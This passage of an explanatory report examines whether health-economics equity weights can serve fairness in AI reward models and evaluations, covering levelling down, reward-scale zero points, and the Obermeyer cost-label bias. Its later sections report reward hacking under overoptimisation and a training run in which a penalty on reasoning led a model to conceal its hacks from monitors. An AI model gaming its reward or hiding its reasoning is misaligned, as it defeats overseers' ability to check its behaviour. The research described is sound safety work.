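A cap on the gap is more dangerous than a floor for rural users because of how it changes the weights in the Lagrangian. Both add to rural users' weight, but the cap also subtracts from urban users' weight. Suppose rural users can't get more than 40 and the developer caps the gap at 10. Urban users could have 60, but the optimiser holds them to 50, because λ rises until their weight is zero. Someone who gave them any positive weight would prefer 60.

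To avoid levelling down, Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend minimum rate constraints, which require an acceptable standard for every group instead of equality between groups. Chen and Hooker would replace limits on disparity with a social welfare function. Under either approach, making the better-served group worse off does not in itself improve the result.

One weakness of floors is that a developer can set one without knowing how much reward other groups will lose. In the original chatbot example, a floor of 50 for rural users is just achievable, but only by reducing urban users' reward to zero. Publishing λ would expose that mistake. A floor also gives a group no extra priority once the group has cleared it, even barely.

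Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to losses that don't help anyone else. If a hospital can scan a fixed number of people, flagging fewer white patients frees scans for Black patients. The white patients' loss is then an opportunity cost, and the hospital has to weigh it against the gain.

### Results for each group

Developers who leave fairness out of training can still use disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting a system's results separately for each group. They can then report the lowest result as a worst-group score, or the difference between the highest and lowest as a gap.

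The gap is the least informative of the three. It is 10 points whether a system finds 80% of cancers in one group and 70% in the other, or 40% and 30%. Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise researchers for reporting only the gap, since readers then can't tell which group a change has helped or harmed. They regard gaps as useful warnings, but object to using them to choose which system to release. If a developer trains 50 versions and picks the most accurate one with a small enough gap, levelling down can occur even though no version was trained with a fairness limit.

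Suppose a hospital is choosing between two AI systems that look for early signs of cancer in two groups of equal size. Model A finds 92% of the cancers in group 1 and 70% in group 2. Model B finds 88% and 73%. The table treats these detection rates the way DCEA treats lifetime health.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | **92** | 88 |
| Group 2 | 70 | **73** |
| Average of the two groups | **81.0** | 80.5 |
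| Worst-group score | 70 | **73** |
| Gap | 22 | **15** |
| EDE at ε = 1 | **80.2** | 80.1 |
| EDE at ε = 3.5 | 78.4 | **79.3** |
| EDE at ε = 10.95 | 74.6 | **77.1** |

Model A has the higher average, but model B has the higher EDE when ε exceeds about 1.25. Choosing B over A loses four points for group 1 and gains three for group 2, which is worthwhile if a point for group 2 counts more than 1.33 times as much as a point for group 1.

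A hospital that saw only the EDE at ε = 3.5 would learn that B scores 0.9 points higher, but not why. A third system that found 79.3% of cancers in both groups would get the same score as B, although it would miss far more cancers in group 1 and far fewer in group 2 than B would.

The hospital's staff need to agree only on whether ε is above or below the threshold of 1.25. Those who favour an ε of 2 and those who favour 10 would both choose B. The median values from the health surveys are all above 1.25 too, though respondents were considering years of healthy life, not detection rates. If a manager thinks ε should be 0.5, the disagreement affects the choice and the hospital has to settle it.

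The results by group show that both systems miss more than a quarter of the cancers in group 2, which neither the EDE nor the threshold reveals. The hospital should ask why before choosing between them. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including training data that come mostly from one group and health records that are less complete for the other. Better records might raise detection in group 2 by more than three points without lowering it in group 1. Dashboards in health policy can likewise reveal gaps between groups that a single summary measure hides.

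The hospital could also set a minimum detection rate for each group before it compares averages. If the minimum is 65%, both systems pass and the hospital picks A for its higher average. If the minimum is 72%, only B passes, so the hospital makes the same choice as someone whose ε is above 1.25, perhaps without realising it.

Group size affects the ε threshold but not the worst-group score. If group 2 made up only 10% of the population, A's average would be 89.8 and B's 86.5. Model B would then have the higher EDE only if ε were above about 10.8, because nine people would lose four points for each person who gained three. B would still have the higher worst-group score, even if group 2 were one person in a million.

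Chance can also decide the result. If the hospital tested each system on a different set of 200 cancers from group 2, a three-point difference could easily arise by chance. The hospital would need about 1,700 cancers per system to be reasonably confident that a difference that size was real, though fewer if both systems examined the same patients. Worst-group scores are especially vulnerable to chance when there are many groups. If a system's true detection rate is 80% in each of 20 groups, and the hospital tests it on 100 cancers from each, the lowest of the 20 results will typically be around 72%.

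Detection rates also don't account for how common the disease is in each group. Suppose each group has 100,000 people, with 500 cancers in group 1 and 1,000 in group 2. Model A would find 460 and 700, a total of 1,160, while model B would find 440 and 730, a total of 1,170. B now ranks higher without any equity weight, because three percentage points in group 2 represent more patients (30) than four in group 1 (20). A full DCEA would also estimate how many QALYs each group gained from earlier treatment, minus the opportunity cost of the system and of following up its false alarms.

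## Do AI rewards have units that equity weights can be applied to?

Equity weights require units of benefit that are comparable between people. Otherwise, nobody can say how much more one person's unit should count than another's. The Atkinson function also needs a zero that isn't arbitrary, because its weights depend on ratios. A system's cancer detection rate meets both requirements, since 70% means the same thing in each of a hospital's patient groups and 0% means that the system found no cancers.

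For the two groups with 60.2 and 72.2 QALYs over a lifetime, the worse-off group's weight at ε = 3.5 is 1.9, whether analysts count in years or months. But if they counted only the QALYs beyond the first 50, the groups would have 10.2 and 22.2, and the weight would rise to about 15. Nobody counts that way, because zero QALYs already has a natural meaning, which is no life at all.

### QALYs qualify by convention

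Researchers often derive quality scores by asking people to trade years in poor health for fewer years in full health, as in Broome's example. *Time and lexicographic preferences in the valuation of EQ-5D-Y* explains that being dead has a value of 0 because the QALY model assumes people are indifferent between health states that last no time, since all of them amount to immediate death.

That argument sets a zero for each person separately, but Jakubczyk (2022), in *What if 0 is not equal to 0*, objects that this doesn't make one person's zero equal to another's. He imagines two friends, Rachel and Ross, who compare death and the worst possible health state with full health. Rachel thinks the worst state is twice as bad as being dead, and Ross thinks being dead is twice as bad as the worst state. On a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1, Rachel's score for the worst state is −1 and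 Ross's is 0.5. The average is −0.25, so society ranks the worst state below death even though the friends' views are mirror images.

Jakubczyk proposes treating the largest possible health gain as equal for everyone. Under that rule, the worst state and death come out equal. When he applied it to Polish survey data, the score for the worst state rose from −0.41 to −0.25 in a simple model and from −0.45 to −0.11 in a more complex one. But his scale is a convention too, since nobody can check whether the largest gain matters as much to one person as to another.

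*Measurement, modeling and QALYs* goes further and calls the zero arbitrary. It notes that scores on one version of the EQ-5D can fall to −0.59, and that different questionnaires give markedly different scores for the same health state. Negative scores probably matter little for lifetime totals, because Skarda and colleagues found them in fewer than 1% of people in their English survey. The disagreement between questionnaires is more serious because it can make an equity weight several times larger or smaller.

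Some economists openly treat the choice of scale as a value judgement. *Quality adjusted life years based on health and consumption* proposes a measure on which 1 means full health plus a standard level of consumption. Decision-makers would pick that level to suit the decision, much as they pick a poverty line. Equity weights can be applied to QALYs because health economists have agreed on a scale like this and debated it publicly, whereas AI developers have no agreed scale for rewards.

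### What a reward model learns from comparisons

Most reward models are based on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1929. If r is the reward of an answer, then:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. When it is 2 higher, they will prefer A 88% of the time. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change the prediction. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual ways to fix this arbitrary constant, such as making all the scores add up to zero or giving one item a score of zero. These rules are convenient, but they aren't based on how much anyone benefits.

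Raters normally compare two answers to the same prompt, so their choices leave a separate constant in the reward undetermined for each prompt. A developer could add 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt and 20 to every answer to another without changing any prediction about which answer raters prefer. *A-IPO* (2025) notes that the baseline can differ for each prompt. Training one network on all the prompts gives each prompt some constant, but these comparisons can't show whether it is the right one. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that if raters only compare code with code, the data provide no basis for comparing rewards for code with rewards for anything else.

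Rewards also have an odd unit, because they measure how reliably people choose one answer over another rather than how much better that answer is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the corrected answer in both cases, so the formula treats the two corrections as equally important.

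Applying equity weights requires much more than knowing how a reward function ranks answers, but ordinary training can sometimes work with the ranking alone. According to *The Sign Estimator* (2025), two reward functions that rank answers in the same order lead to the same trained model, provided that training includes no penalty for moving away from the original model.

### Moving the zero

Suppose a chatbot's average reward is 1 for group A and 2 for group B, and the developer uses an Atkinson function with ε = 3. Group A's weight relative to group B's is then (2 ÷ 1)³ = 8. If the developer adds the same constant to every reward, this weight changes.

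| Constant added | Group A | Group B | Weight on group A (group B = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Undefined |
| −0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1,331 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 10 | 11 | 12 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 101 | 102 | 1.03 |

Every row fits the raters' choices equally well. A developer who reports using ε = 3 therefore tells outsiders almost nothing about how much priority group A received. Requiring the scores to add up to zero doesn't help, because it makes some of them negative and the Atkinson function works only with positive numbers.

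Heidari and colleagues had to choose a zero point for benefit in their welfare function. In one version, a person's benefit is the prediction minus the true value, plus 1. Someone whose prediction is 0.5 too low has a benefit of 0.5, and someone whose prediction is accurate has a benefit of 1. At ε = 3, the first person's weight is 8 times the second's. If the formula added 10 instead of 1, it would be 1.17 times the second's.

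The weights in Kolm's function depend on differences between rewards, so they stay the same if the developer adds one constant to everyone's reward. With α = 1, group A's weight is e¹, or about 2.7, whatever the constant. But the weights can change if the constant varies by topic. Suppose group A asks only about rent and group B asks only about holidays. Raters never compare answers across the two topics, so the developer could add 3 to the reward for every answer about rent and still predict every choice correctly. Group A's average would rise from 1 to 4 while group B's stayed at 2. Group B would then appear to be worse off and get a weight of about 7.4.

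Training for the worst-off group has the same weakness. In MaxMin-RLHF, each group's reward model has its own free constant, so the developer can't tell from the comparisons alone which group has the lowest average reward. A cap on the gap between groups is just as arbitrary unless the developer fixes the constants some other way.

The next table shows which changes to the scale can alter a rule's ranking of finished systems.

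| Rule | Same constant for everyone | Different constant for each group | New unit for everyone | New unit for one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | No effect | No effect | No effect | Can alter it |
| Atkinson | Can alter it | Can alter it | No effect | Can alter it, except at ε = 1 |
| Kolm | No effect | Can alter it | Can alter it | Can alter it |
| Maximin | No effect | Can alter it | No effect | Can alter it |

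Fixed weights suit reward models better than more sophisticated formulas do, because adding a constant to the rewards changes every system's total by the same amount and so leaves their ranking unchanged. Health economists criticise these crude multipliers for ignoring how badly off people are. Fixed weights still require the rewards to share a common unit.

Evaluation scores usually have a more obvious zero than rewards, but a developer may still have two reasonable choices. Suppose two chatbots take a test in two languages, with four options per question, and their scores match the figures in the hospital example. Model A answers 92% of questions correctly in one language and 70% in the other, and model B answers 88% and 73%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the developer could measure scores from either 0% or 25%.

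| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | 92 and 70 | 88 and 73 |
| EDE at ε = 1 | **80.2** | 80.1 |
| Points above guessing | 67 and 45 | 63 and 48 |
| EDE at ε = 1 | 54.9 | **55.0** |

Moving the zero changes which model is preferred, even though the test answers are the same. At ε = 1, model B is preferred whenever the zero is above 16%. Moving the zero to 25% also lowers the value of ε at which the two models tie, from 1.25 to about 0.86. The simple average favours model A by half a point with either zero. Zero correct answers and zero knowledge are both sensible choices for the zero, so a developer who uses an Atkinson function should report the result for each.

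### When one group answers less consistently

Even with the constants settled, a reward model can understate the stakes for a user who chooses inconsistently. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes each user's choices with a Bradley–Terry formula, in which a number, β (beta), multiplies the difference in benefit between two answers. A high β means the user nearly always picks the better answer.

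Suppose the better answer is worth 1 more than the worse one to everyone in two groups, but β is 2 in the first group and 0.5 in the second. The first group picks the better answer 88% of the time and the second only 62% of the time, perhaps because its members are reading in a second language. Reward models fitted to each group's choices would put the difference in value between the answers at 2 for the first group and 0.5 for the second. The second group would appear to have a quarter as much at stake, and it would need an equity weight of 4 to count equally. The mistake can't be detected from the comparisons, because a group that chose as carefully as the first but cared a quarter as much would produce the same data as the second.

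Raters may also choose partly from habit. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies raters with limited attention who fall back on a default, such as a preference for concise answers or familiar formats. A Bradley–Terry model can fit such choices perfectly, but its scores then reflect habit as well as benefit, and this error will differ between groups if their habits differ.

Gölz and colleagues also show that losing this information can reduce the average benefit even without equity weights. They assume that every user's benefit lies between 0 and 1. When β is 5, users prefer the best possible answer to the worst possible one 99% of the time. If each user supplies one comparison, then for any training method there is some population in which the best achievable average benefit is at least 2.5 times what the method delivers. This is a worst case, so typical losses may be much smaller.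 But a developer who can't reliably maximise the plain average is unlikely to be able to maximise a weighted one from the same data.

Nash welfare avoids the problem of units because it multiplies the groups' outcomes. Doubling one group's rewards doubles every system's score and leaves the ranking unchanged. A developer can also remove the arbitrary constants added to rewards by measuring each group's reward as a gain over the original chatbot's answers to the same prompts. Economists have long used this product of gains to study bargaining. But every group then starts from zero, however well or badly the original chatbot served it. The rule therefore shares out gains without giving priority to people who were badly off to begin with, and that priority is the main reason for having equity weights.

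### Asking people how much they care

The obvious remedy is to collect cardinal feedback, which records how much better one answer is than another, not just which is better. Whitfill and Slocum proved that comparisons alone can't always identify the best model, even when only one person's preferences count. For example, one model might be better on a medical prompt and another on a prompt about style. Two people could agree about which answer is better on each prompt, and so give identical feedback, but disagree about which prompt matters more. Any method that uses only comparisons would have to pick the same model for both people, and would be wrong for one.

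Five labellers said how much they would pay to replace the worse of two answers with the better one, giving more than 25,000 judgements in total. They reported that naming an amount made each comparison take 6% to 10% longer. In one test, they also said which of two models they preferred overall, when the models differed on only three prompts. Training on the amounts picked the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training only on which answer was better.

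In a more realistic test with a small chatbot, the two methods were right about equally often. Training on payments did better when the researchers weighted each case by its importance to the labellers (57% against 53%) and worse when the answers differed only in style (56% against 67%). A developer would want this result if style matters less, and it is good evidence that people can report how strong their preferences are. However, the payments were hypothetical, and people may answer differently when spending real money.

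Money is a poor unit for comparing people, however. Suppose an improvement helps a rich user and a poor user equally, but the rich user would pay $10 for it and the poor user only $1. A reward measured in dollars counts the rich user's benefit ten times as much, which amounts to an equity weight that favours the rich. Whitfill and Slocum treat the labellers as estimating a single preference, the developer's. They aren't trying to combine the interests of different users, and they don't claim to solve this problem. They also acknowledge that each prompt keeps its own free constant.

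They do normalise by person, dividing each labeller's payments by their standard deviation, which measures how much that labeller's payments vary. This would remove the rich user's advantage, but it would also remove real differences in what people have at stake. In the college example, low-income students gained 8 more from information about the grant than from essay advice, while high-income students gained 1 more from the essay advice. If a developer rescaled these gaps so that each student's counted as 1, the essay advice would win by 80% to 20%, as in a majority vote. The distortion would be milder across many prompts, because a student with a lot at stake on one question may have little at stake on the next, but people who depend on a chatbot for everything would still lose influence.

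Jakubczyk's proposal and the 0-to-1 scale that Gölz and colleagues use both give everyone's scale the same length. This is defensible as a form of equal treatment, and a developer could adopt it openly. She should then present it as a decision about how much each person's interests count, because it partly determines that before anyone has chosen an equity weight.

### A natural unit can still measure the wrong thing

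Another remedy is to assess fairness by counting outcomes in natural units, such as tasks completed, loans approved or cancers found, instead of using rewards. These units have a clear zero and need no comparisons between answers, but they can leave out how much an outcome is worth to each person. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* gives the example of a school that trains a model to predict which students will pass an exam if they receive extra help. Maximising accuracy treats every success alike, even though passing may be worth far more to some students than to others.

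The best-known failure of a natural unit comes from health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care from dedicated nurses and doctors. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score, and patients in the top 3% qualified automatically. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict each patient's health care costs for the following year.

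The score predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score. Because Black patients received less care for the same level of illness, they cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the gap in health between Black and White patients with the same score would raise the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

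Dollars meet every formal requirement for an equity weight, since they have a true zero and the same unit for everybody. But applying a welfare function to them would have made things worse. Black patients in the study cost more on average than White patients ($8,442 a year against $7,540) because they were sicker, with 1.9 active chronic illnesses against 1.2. An analyst who treated spending as the benefit would conclude that White patients were worse off and, at ε = 3.5, would give them a weight of about 1.5.

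Multiplying Black patients' predicted costs by some factor would move more of them into the programme, but not necessarily the right ones. Of two equally ill Black patients, one might have a predicted cost of $20,000 and the other, who can't get to a specialist, $2,000. A weight of 2 raises these figures to $40,000 and $4,000, so the patient who is missing out on care still ranks far below the other.

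Changing what the algorithm predicted worked better. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new versions on the same kind of data and looked at the 3% of patients each one ranked highest.

| What the algorithm predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
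| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

None of these versions used race or an equity weight. Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients and also found more illness, so there was no trade-off between fairness and total benefit that required a weight.

Doctors' judgement did little to correct the score. They could see patients' records and had a say in who joined the programme, and 19.2% of those who enrolled were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while picking those with the most predicted illness would have given 26.9%. A separate fairness criterion therefore offers limited protection when the main number measures the wrong thing.

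The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers to predict a mixture of health and cost instead, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same scores, by 84%. Milliman, another company that sells cost-based risk scores, has since tested its own models for this kind of bias.

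More recent work looks for bad labels before anyone uses the algorithm. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used a method called AEquity to revisit the choice between total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. The method could identify the outcome that produced the least bias from a sample of only 1,024 patients.

Other researchers have studied the formulas the US government uses to pay private Medicare plans, which mostly cover older people. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025) presents two algorithms for spending the money more fairly, in a programme costing more than $450 billion a year. A study described in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Medicare Study Shows Fair Payments for Diverse Populations Are Possible* (2025) found that new formulas could reduce disparities without disrupting the payment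 system. Fairer payments may give insurers a reason to spend more on neglected patients, but they don't determine which patients get extra care.

A method like AEquity can only choose among recorded outcomes. Even the count of chronic conditions, the best of the three labels in the original study, includes only those a doctor has diagnosed, so it too will miss some of the patients who have the most trouble getting care.

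## Does an equity weight still work when a machine optimises it?

In health policy, an equity weight changes the scores of a few options that people have already designed. The bowel cancer study compared four options. At worst, a wrong weight could have ranked the worst of them first, and a committee could still have rejected it. In AI training, the weight helps determine what kind of system is created. Training can produce behaviour that nobody would have proposed, and no committee reviews the options while it runs.

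### Small changes and large ones

Most health programmes barely alter the distribution of health. In the study by Asaria and colleagues, standard screening raised average lifetime health from 69.260 to 69.300 QALYs, and the universal reminder raised it to 69.302. Among areas with fewer residents from the Indian subcontinent, screening raised men's lifetime health from 60.22 to 60.24 QALYs in the most deprived areas and from 72.16 to 72.21 in the least deprived. At ε = 10.95, the weight on the most deprived men relative to the least deprived was 7.25 before screening and 7.28 after it, so an analyst could calculate the weight once and keep it.

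Suppose one group has 60 QALYs per person and another group of the same size has 72. At the same ε, the weight on the worse-off group is 7.4. If that group rises to 70, its weight falls to 1.4. An analyst who used 7.4 throughout would value the ten extra QALYs as highly as 74 for the better-off group. If the analyst instead reduced the weight as the group gained QALYs, the value would be about 35.

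The fixed weight would then favour a programme that gave the worse-off group 5 more QALYs per person and took 30 from the other group, because 5 × 7.4 is 37. The groups would end up with 75 and 42.

A health committee is unlikely to see such a proposal, but a training procedure can go as far as the trade-offs allow. In the earlier example of a chatbot with urban and rural users, the best achievable rewards satisfy U² + 4R² = 10,000. The table shows the results training would produce under fixed weights of 2 and 7, and under Atkinson functions with the two English survey values of ε that roughly correspond to those weights.

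| Rule | Urban reward | Rural reward |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 89 | 22 |
| Fixed weight of 2 on rural users | 71 | 35 |
| Fixed weight of 7 on rural users | 27 | 48 |
| Atkinson, ε = 3.5 | 56 | 41 |
| Atkinson, ε = 10.95 | 49 | 44 |

A fixed weight of 7 overshoots equality and leaves urban users with little more than half the reward of rural users. The dispute over whether the right weight is nearer 2 or 7 also matters far more here than in Malawi, where equity weights barely changed which treatments were chosen from a fixed list. The developer has a continuous range of possible chatbots, and every change in the weight selects a different one.

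The two Atkinson functions give similar results because the weight on rural users falls as their reward rises. But an Atkinson function needs a reward scale with a meaningful zero, which most reward models lack. The developer therefore has to choose between a rule that depends on an arbitrary constant and a rule that can overshoot.

### From selective evidence to reward hacking

So far the example has assumed that the rewards measure real benefits. In practice, anyone judged by a score has a reason to improve the score itself. NICE's *Health inequalities modular update* (2025) describes a workshop it held for 21 current and former committee members. They broadly supported NICE's plans for evidence on inequality, but worried that companies would "game" the system by submitting only favourable evidence.

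Suppose a company could choose from three ways of grouping patients, three assumptions about who bears the opportunity cost and two about who takes up the treatment. It could run all 18 analyses and submit the one most favourable to its treatment. NICE's rules remove much of this freedom by fixing the standard assumptions and requiring tests of less favourable ones. Companies must also state, with evidence, how likely the treatment is to widen or narrow the health gap in the general population. Outside assessors can also find errors, as they did in the exa-cel appraisal.

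AI developers use a similar selection process on a much larger scale. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers to a request and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when a developer takes such a process too far. They tested best-of-n sampling with up to 60,000 answers per request, and also tested reinforcement learning.

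Human judgements are expensive, so they let one large reward model stand in for people and called its verdict the gold score. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, using 90,000 comparisons in the main experiments, and then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the imitations. The gold score rose at first and then fell, even though the imitation's score was still going up. They described the gold score with two formulas:

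best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

Here d measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and a and b depend on the reward model. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = a ÷ 2b and returns to its starting value at d = a ÷ b, so moving twice the best distance loses the whole gain. Under the second formula, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the best distance.

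Larger reward models and more comparisons made the problem less severe. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A disadvantaged group may supply very few comparisons. If a developer trains a separate reward model for that group and gives it a high equity weight, the system will optimise most strongly for the least reliable score.

A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose the true benefits of different answers vary equally for a majority and a minority. The error in the minority's reward model has the same variance as the true benefit, and the error in the majority's has a quarter of that variance. If everything is independent and normally distributed, error accounts for 38% of the apparent gain when both groups have equal weight, and for 48% when the minority has a weight of 3. The minority still gains more than it would with equal weights,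 but its true gain is only half the gain estimated by its reward model.

Random error of this kind can slow the true gain but not reverse it. Since the gold score fell, Gao and colleagues concluded that there must also be another cause. One possible cause is that the optimised models found answers that the reward models consistently overrated. When a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, researchers call it reward hacking.

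*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and finds that the reinforcement-learning formula fits them too. Correcting for the length of answers did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers added known biases to rewards based on rubrics, which are checklists for grading answers. When the reward favoured certain wording or self-praise, it kept rising while a clean version of the score fell or levelled off. But the models did not exploit a tone bias on one dataset or a format bias on another. The researchers suspect that these behaviours were too rare for the models to discover in the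 time available. If so, seeing no gaming of a fairness term in a short training run is weak evidence that a longer run would show none.

### Penalties that move the problem

Many fairness terms are penalties for a measurable fault, such as a gap between groups. Experiments with other penalties show how such a term could go wrong. Reward models often favour long answers, so in *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small chatbot with a penalty for length. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right, though its results on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Neither problem arose in training without the penalty, so the penalty caused both.

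A fairness penalty could shift the problem in the same way. Suppose a developer penalises a chatbot for giving shorter answers in Swahili than in English. Training could close the gap by padding the Swahili answers, which would then look fairer without being any more useful.

Developers may not notice this. Lamparth and colleagues proved that tests on a fixed set of answers can't reliably show whether a bias has disappeared or moved elsewhere, even if the testers know the true value of every answer in the set, because the trained chatbot writes different answers from those in the test. Testing the chatbot's own answers for several faults at once can distinguish the two cases. None of 30 published works on reducing such biases reported the evidence needed to show that its method had succeeded.

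A penalty can also hide a fault. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with it became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

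In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use this result to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A lender could make the same mistake by penalising an AI system whenever its explanations mention an applicant's neighbourhood, because the system might stop mentioning neighbourhoods but continue to use them.

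### How much evidence concerns fairness itself?

Very little research tests whether optimisation exploits a fairness term, but some of the evidence is reassuring. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) describes a system that learned to detect fraudulent transactions. Its objectives were performance, equal treatment of groups and similar treatment of similar individuals. The researchers then biased the performance reward by adding 0.1 either for all transactions from one continent or only for those to one merchant. The system earned more performance reward, but its fairness scores stayed about the same.

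That experiment suggests that a fairness term can withstand a biased main reward, but it didn't test whether a system could raise its fairness score without treating people more fairly. *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (2025) is closer to chatbot training, but it is mainly about biases between categories and lengths of answer, and includes only a simple test of social bias. It leaves the connection with reward hacking to future work.

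The best evidence is the levelling down that Mittelstadt and colleagues describe. It resembles reward hacking, because the system meets an equality rule as written but defeats the rule's purpose.

The minimum standards they recommend instead are harder to game, but they can still be gamed. Suppose a system finds 60% of the cancers in a group by flagging 10% of its members, and the developer requires it to find 70%. The system could meet that requirement by flagging a random quarter of the remaining members. The share of people flagged would rise to 32.5%, but the system would be no better at telling who is ill. Training could produce this result if the objective didn't count false alarms in that group.

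### Leaving fairness out is not safe either

Leaving fairness out of the objective to avoid these failures creates another problem, because optimisation can sacrifice whatever is omitted. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled a world with limited resources where people value several things and the objective includes only some of them. They proved that if optimisation settles on a final state, everything left out ends up at its lowest possible level. This is because, while any of it remains above that level, the system can give up a little of it to get more of something the objective includes.

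Their example is a system that recommends online content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the designers include only the first two in its objective. As the system optimises these, the total value to people rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. The same thing happens whichever two of the four the designers choose.

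How far this argument supports equity weights depends on what the objective leaves out. If the chatbot's objective counted only urban users, rural users would end up with nothing. An ordinary average does count rural users and leaves them with 22, so omitting an equity weight is less dangerous than omitting a group. The argument is stronger for harms that the reward doesn't record, such as a condescending tone that only one group notices. An equity weight wouldn't help with those, because it can only multiply what the reward measures.

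An objective that rises with everything people value can still lead to a bad outcome if it trades those things off at the wrong rate. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied such objectives in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In their example, an AI system runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. With the wrong trade-off, it could sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

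Such an objective can lead to any outcome in which having more of one thing means having less of another, including the worst of these outcomes. For the chatbot, a badly wrong equity weight could therefore leave one group with almost nothing, but it would not cause levelling down, as a cap on the gap between groups could.

Cross and colleagues prove that harmful objectives of this kind exist, but they do not show that training is likely to produce them. For a group clearly neglected in the training data, a modest weight seems safer than none, provided the developer limits how far training can go and checks what happens to the other groups.

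### Safeguards

Recalculating the weights during training can prevent overshooting. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that this can work if people update the objective regularly, the system changes the world slowly enough between updates, and each updated objective includes the things that matter most at that point. In their model, people's situation then keeps improving until the things they care about matter about equally, although the proof doesn't establish how large the improvement is. The proof also assumes that the system wastes no resources and doesn't prevent people from changing its objective.

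The speed limit is essential, as the chatbot example shows. Equal weights give urban users four times the reward of rural users. At ε = 10.95, the Atkinson weight on rural users is then about 3.9 million. If the developer held that weight fixed and trained to completion, rural users would get 50 and urban users almost nothing. The next update would reverse the weights and shift almost all the reward to urban users. With small steps, the weight would fall to about 3.6 as training settled near rewards of 49 for urban users and 44 for rural users.

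Developers can also limit how hard they optimise, commonly by penalising a chatbot for moving away from its original behaviour. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, and did not raise the score for a given amount of change in behaviour. Stopping at the right time requires an independent measure of the true score, because the reward keeps rising after the true score peaks.

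Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers, which choose at random from the best few per cent of options instead of always taking the best. Suppose a chatbot picks at random from the top 1% of the original model's answers. If the original model would give a particular harmful answer once in a million times, the quantilizer will give it at most once in 10,000. An optimiser that always chose the highest-scoring answer would give it every time if the reward model mistakenly ranked it first.

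Both methods keep a system close to where it started, which is a problem when the starting point is unfair. If the original model almost never gives a good answer in Swahili, the best 1% of its Swahili answers may still be poor. Caution about a wrong weight can then preserve the disadvantage the weight was supposed to correct. Better training data for the neglected group would help more than stronger optimisation.

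Held-out measures, which developers keep out of the training objective, can reveal both kinds of failure. For the chatbot, testers could ask rural users whether its advice solved their problems, instead of relying on the reward model for rural users. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising against both the original and the corrected reward, then reporting changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as accuracy. A fairness test would need to report these results separately for each group. But if a developer uses a held-out score to choose which version to release, that score becomes a target too, and she needs another measure to check the version she chose.

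People can then review the finished system before release, as a NICE committee reviews a drug. They could compare several versions trained with different weights, see who gains and loses under each, and reject them all if necessary. This would restore the kind of choice health economists take for granted, between a few options.

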